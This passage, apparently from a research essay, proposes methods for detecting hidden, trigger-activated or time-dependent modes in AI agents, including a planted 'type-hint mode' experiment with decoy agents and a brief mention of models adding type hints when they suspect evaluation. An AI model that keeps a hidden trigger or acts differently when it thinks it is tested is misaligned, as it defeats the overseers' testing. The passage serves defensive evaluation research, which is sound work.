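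Tests can also miss a policy that depends on the order of events or on elapsed time. An agent might ignore a warning that comes before a request but obey one that comes after it, and a test that always uses the same order would not detect this. Five events can occur in 120 orders. Active automata learning offers a systematic way to choose which ones to try, but a language model's output varies randomly, so the tester would have to repeat each sequence. To test for the effect of elapsed time, the tester can vary the number of steps and the number of minutes separately, as with the thermostat and the fixed timer. An agent can respond to the number of minutes that have passed only if something in its surroundings, such as a time stamp, reveals it, so the tester may be able to change the apparent time without waiting.

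Identification could also help testers count an agent's policies. Suppose the agent makes ten similar decisions in each run and breaks a rule in 6% of them. If it has one policy and the decisions are independent, 54% of runs contain no violation. If it instead spends one run in ten in a mode that breaks the rule in 60% of decisions, and never breaks it otherwise, the overall rate is still 6%, but about 90% of runs contain no violation. A hidden Markov model could detect the difference if the tester repeats each task to rule out differences in task difficulty, which could produce the same pattern.

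These methods work best when the modes behave very differently. With violation rates of 10% and 90%, two decisions are usually enough to favour the right mode by 20 to one. With rates of 2% and 6%, it takes about 112 decisions, and if the agent switches more often than that, the tester can't follow the modes within a single run. For rare behaviour, a paired test with hundreds of separate runs is therefore more realistic than learning an automaton.

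### A test with a planted mode

An experiment on agents with a known, harmless mode could show whether identification adds anything in practice. Type hints, which are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds, would make a suitable marker because a program can easily count them. Baek and colleagues similarly instructed models to add type hints whenever they suspected an evaluation.

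An experimenter could wrap an ordinary language model in a small program that secretly instructs it to add type hints to its code under certain conditions, such as when a task description contains a harmless word like "harbour". The experimenter would know the true mode at every step, while the testers would see only the tasks and the code.

| Agent | When it enters the type-hint mode |
|---|---|
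| Decoy | Never, but it has an odd habit, such as unusual variable names |
| Immediate | Only for tasks that contain the trigger |
| Counted | For five tasks after the trigger |
| Timed | For ten minutes after the trigger |
| Event-ended | From the trigger until a task contains a second word |
| Drifting | Never, but type hints gradually become more common |

Suppose the agents add type hints to 90% of programs in the special mode and 10% otherwise. Before the experiment, the organisers would check that each planted mode changed the agent's behaviour, as Taylor and colleagues did with their passwords. The testers would receive a list of 20 possible trigger words and try each one ten times in fresh sessions. They would flag a word if at least six of its ten programs had type hints. This rule would detect an immediate trigger more than 99% of the time, with about a 0.3% chance of any false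 alarm across all 20 words.

The screening would find only the trigger, so the testers would next vary the time between tasks. With a task every two minutes, the counted and timed agents would both leave the mode after five tasks. With a task every 30 seconds, the counted agent would still leave after five, but the timed agent would stay in the mode for 20. To distinguish these agents from the event-ended one, the testers would give the trigger, then try the other words on the list to see which, if any, ended the mode.

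A second team would get the same agents and the same number of queries but use only paired tests. Both teams would then predict the type hints in new sessions, with different orders and timings. If the first team's predictions were no better, its extra methods would not have helped with these agents. The organisers would also count how often each team reported a mode in a decoy or mistook drift for a switch. If a team raised no false alarms on ten decoys, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Decoys of this kind would take little work to make, so the organisers could use 59, the number needed to lower that limit to 5%, as in the null test described earlier.

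In a harder version, the organisers would train the mode into an open-weight model, so that the mode's boundaries were less exact than those of a program. This would resemble a real agent more closely, though a deliberately trained mode might still differ from one that arose by accident. In another version, the list of words would leave out the true trigger. The testers should then report only that none of the listed words switched the agent, and the organisers could measure how often the testers instead declared that the agent had no modes.
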